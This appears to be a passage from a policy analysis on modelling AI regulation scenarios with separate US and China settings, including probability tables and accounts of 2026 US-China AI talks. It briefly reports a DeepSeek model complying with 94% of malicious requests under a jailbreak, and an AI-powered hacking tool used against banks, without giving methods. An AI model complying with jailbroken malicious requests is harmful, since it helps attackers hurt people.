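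Another recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the present choice as one between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A subsidised American model would reduce dependence on China. This matters because some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. But attackers could also download the American weights and remove their safeguards just as easily.

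None of these purchasing rules would stop criminals. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models inside the banks would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker was the one using the model, and the banks had only their own security to protect them.

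## Writing scenarios with a separate value for each leading state

Foreign rules only partly constrain American and Chinese developers, so a scenario about frontier AI still has to state what each government does at home. The simplest way is to replace the single worldwide governance setting, "weak" or "strong", with one for the United States and one for China, which gives four possible worlds.

In the examples below, a country is strong if its officials can stop a developer from releasing a model that fails a test for catastrophic risk. Every other country is weak, including one that only requires developers to publish their safety policies.

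### The four worlds

If regulation is strong in both countries, a developer whose model fails the test has to fix it or keep it off the market, whether the company is in San Francisco or Hangzhou. This doesn't require a treaty. Washington and Beijing might act for separate domestic reasons, run different tests and refuse to share the results with each other.

If only the United States has strong AI regulation, American developers have to satisfy officials while their Chinese competitors decide for themselves what is safe. Their record so far is not encouraging. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It also cites US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with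 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a motive to choose unflattering figures.

China could become the only leading state with strong AI regulation. This could happen if Beijing added tests for help with weapons and loss of control to the clearance it already requires, and Congress overrode American state laws without replacing them. American developers would then have little to restrain them except their own promises.

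If neither country has strong AI governance, developers in both follow voluntary policies, along with laws on disclosure and content. This is roughly the situation in December 2026. A serious accident might push both governments to act, or only the government of the country where it happened.

### How likely the unequal worlds are

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the United States a 40% chance of being strong by the end of 2030 and China a 50% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both are strong is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The chance is also 20% for the United States alone, 30% for China alone and 30% for neither. There is therefore a 50% chance that exactly one of them is strong.

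A planner with a single axis might average the two forecasts and write down a 45% chance of "strong global governance", which is more than twice the chance that both countries have strong governance.

The outcomes may not be independent, because one government may copy the other or the same accident may alarm both. Let p and q be the two countries' chances of being strong, and b the chance that both are. Then

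chance of an unequal world = p + q − 2b

The table keeps p at 40% and q at 50%, and changes only b.

| Both strong | US only | China only | Neither | Unequal worlds together | Chance that China is strong if the US is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 20% (independent) | 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 100% |

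The more closely the two countries move together, the less a single axis loses. If both are strong 30% of the time, the share of unequal worlds falls from 50% to 30%. In the last row that share is only 10%, and one worldwide setting would correctly describe the other 90%.

Moving together isn't necessarily better. Between the second and third rows, the chance that both countries are strong rises by ten points, but so does the chance that neither is. Fear of a rival could produce this kind of link. Anthropic argues that in a close race, governments could become reluctant to regulate because they might fall behind. That would tend to keep both countries weak.

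### When the extra detail is worth having

Giving each leading state its own value is worth the trouble if someone would act differently depending on which country regulates. For example, a foundation that can afford only one policy team has to choose between Washington and Beijing, and a single rating of "weak" for global governance doesn't help it choose.

The four worlds add very little for some purposes, such as estimating the average yearly risk. In the earlier worked example, the yearly risk from two equally dangerous states is 2.0% if both are regulated, 10.9% if one is and 19.0% if neither is. Weighting these risks by the probabilities in the table gives an average of 11.5%, whether the chance that both states have strong regulation is 20% or 30%. Estimating this average therefore requires a forecast for each country, but not an estimate of how the two are linked.

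The answer changes if one state is much more dangerous than the other. In the version of the example where the state that is behind is a fifth as dangerous as the one ahead, the two unequal worlds have yearly risks of 3.0% and 10.2%. A scenario that merged them under "medium governance" would hide this difference.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments talked about AI more in 2026 than they had before. After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

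A summit later that month produced a plan for further meetings and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

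In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their public positions remained far apart. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

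The most specific result was an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even if both militaries comply, the agreement puts no duty on companies that train frontier models.

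These talks justify only a small departure from treating the two countries' rules as independent. The rules would be much more closely linked if each government promised to regulate its developers if the other did, but neither has announced such a promise. The incident channel could matter later, because a credible warning about a dangerous model might lead both governments to act on the same evidence.

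Rivalry continues alongside the talks. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The midterms and the American forecast

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which changes the outlook for the United States only. The victory gives them new power over investigations, spending and legislation, as Franzen (2026) explains in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

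Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong frontier AI law in the first few months of 2027. Hashim predicts that this law will be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The predicted law would require testing and official approval of the most powerful models and would override fewer state laws than the bill. Such a law would make the United States count as strong under the definition used here.

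Trump could still block a federal AI law with his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign anyway, because AI companies are toning down their opposition and the public cares more about AI than it did. That guess is reasonable, but Trump is hard to predict, so a forecaster should probably raise the chance of a US law without treating one as likely.

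Suppose the forecaster raises the probability of strong regulation in the United States from 40% to 60% and leaves China's at 50%. If the two are independent, the chance that only the United States has strong regulation rises from 20% to 30%, and so does the chance that both countries do. A single axis based on the average would move from 45% to 55% without showing that the whole change came from the United States.

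### Signs of change in China

China had no event comparable to the midterms, and its regulators kept adding narrow rules, including new ones on AI agents and companion services. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach.

China's rules on AI companions suggest that its regulators listen to industry. The final version, issued in April, applies only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, whereas the draft covered human-like AI more generally. It also dropped a requirement that a human take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user is thinking about suicide, in favor of a softer duty. But protections for children became stricter, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

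Official interest in catastrophic risk has grown in China, mostly in documents that don't bind developers. In September 2025, a national standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which added loss of control to its list of risks (China Briefing). A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) highlights the framework's call for a system of safety assessments and describes China as trying to improve frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation.

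A forecaster could reasonably leave the probability for China unchanged. But under the small-incision approach, Beijing could add one targeted rule on frontier models fairly quickly, so a low probability for next year is compatible with a much higher one for 2030.

### Two published frameworks that treat the leading states separately

Some scenario writers already give one of the two leading states its own value, though for something other than regulation. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, American officials tighten controls on chips, act against distillation and speed up the use of AI in democracies, and American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the officials fail to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

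The two scenarios differ in American policy. China wants to catch up in both, and its success depends on how much American technology it can get. Neither scenario specifies what either government requires of its own developers. The larger American lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but the paper doesn't say whether Congress uses it.

The scenarios also leave out the possibilities that the United States acts and China keeps pace anyway, or that the United States does nothing and China still falls behind. Anthropic has a reason to doubt that China could keep pace, since it cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That supports giving this possibility a low probability, but a planner would still want to see it. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, is harsher.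 It compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma and accuses the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman present a larger framework in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They ask whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI widely. Each question has two possible answers, so the framework has eight worlds.

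Sullivan and Feldman's framework has a separate setting for China but not for the United States, because they want to test American policy. For a world where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, they consider two options if China is racing, a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and a fragile agreement on mutual restraint. If China is not racing, they think the United States could more comfortably slow down on its own to let safety work catch up.

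| Framework | What varies for the United States | What varies for China | National rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Action on chips, distillation and adoption | Nothing directly, since its ambition is fixed | No separate setting |
| Sullivan and Feldman | The policy under test | Racing or not racing | No separate setting |
| The four worlds above | Strong or weak rules | Strong or weak rules | A setting for each state |

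Whether a state is racing is a poor proxy for whether its regulation is weak. China could race under strict safety rules, or stop racing and leave its developers unregulated. A planner interested in both racing and regulation would need a separate setting for each in China, or would have to explain why one follows from the other.

### Defining "strong" by events

Two forecasters who disagree about whether a country will have "strong governance" may only be defining the term differently. They can avoid this by choosing an event that anyone could check on a given date. The choice of event matters for the United States and China, because three plausible definitions put the two countries in three different scenarios in December 2026.

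| A country is strong if | United States | China | Present world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public | Weak | Strong | China only |
| Large developers have binding duties written for catastrophic risk | Strong, through state laws | Weak | US only |
| The law lets officials block a model because it fails a test for catastrophic risk | Weak | Weak | Neither |

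The last definition is the most useful for frontier risk, although it is hard to meet. A forecast question could be whether such a law will apply, by December 31, 2028, to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The wording should be the same for both countries. A question about enforcement would be harder to settle for China, where less enforcement is public, so a published test standard might have to serve as evidence.

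### Forecasting China's response to an American law

Separate forecasts for each country still don't show how one country's regulation may depend on another's. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because they don't show how a decision would change the outcome, and recommend conditional questions. Here, a forecaster would estimate the chance that China's AI regulation becomes strong by 2030 if Congress passes a strong law in 2027, and the chance if it doesn't.

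In the row of the first table where both are strong 30% of the time, those two chances are 75% and 33%. If they stay the same while the American chance rises from 40% to 60%, China's overall chance becomes

0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 33% ≈ 58%

This is eight points higher than before, even though nothing has happened in China.

That calculation is right only if Beijing would respond to an American law. The two countries might instead tend to regulate at around the same time because the same accident would frighten both, and an election in Kansas and Texas does not help predict accidents. To separate the two explanations, the forecaster can estimate the chance of Chinese rules if an American law passes because of the midterms, in a year with no major accident. If the estimate for China falls back to 50%, American legislation is not a way to influence Chinese rules.

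### Letting the settings change over time

Fixed values for each country don't show that unequal governance may be temporary. Suppose the United States adopts strong governance in 2027 and China then has a 25% chance of following each year. The chance that both have strong governance after three years is 1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or about 58%, and the average wait is four years. That is much longer than an American lead of four to nine months, so a scenario that ends with strong governance in both countries should also describe the years in between.

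A state's setting can also reverse. A later president or Congress could weaken a law passed in 2027, just as President Trump revoked President Biden's order. In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, China could switch to racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

Planners can start from one world and decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, rather than write out every possible path. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI systems completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. Triggers for governance could include a presidential signature on a frontier AI law, or a Chinese rule that adds loss-of-control tests to the clearance process.

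### Whether to add a third state

The obvious objection is that the number of worlds grows too quickly. Adding the European Union would turn four worlds into eight, which would be a lot for a short meeting like the OECD's.

Eight worlds are manageable for a longer project, since Sullivan and Feldman built their article around that number. But a third state should have its own value only if it would change a decision. European rules might matter to a developer deciding whether to make one model for every market, but an American official who wants to know whether China will follow a new law can treat them as background.

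A setting also adds little when its value is nearly certain. If the EU has a 90% chance of being strong, independently of the others, the four extra worlds in which it is weak share only 10% of the probability. A planner could write the usual four worlds with a strong EU and add one short variant in which the EU is weak. A third setting would be much easier to justify if another country's developers reached the frontier, because Sullivan and Feldman include China as the main American competitor there.

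Planners can also merge worlds that lead to the same choice. If a government would build the same defences against cyberattacks whenever at least one leading state is weak, it needs only two worlds for that decision, "both strong" and "at least one weak". To decide where to send its diplomats, it has to separate "US only" from "China only" again.
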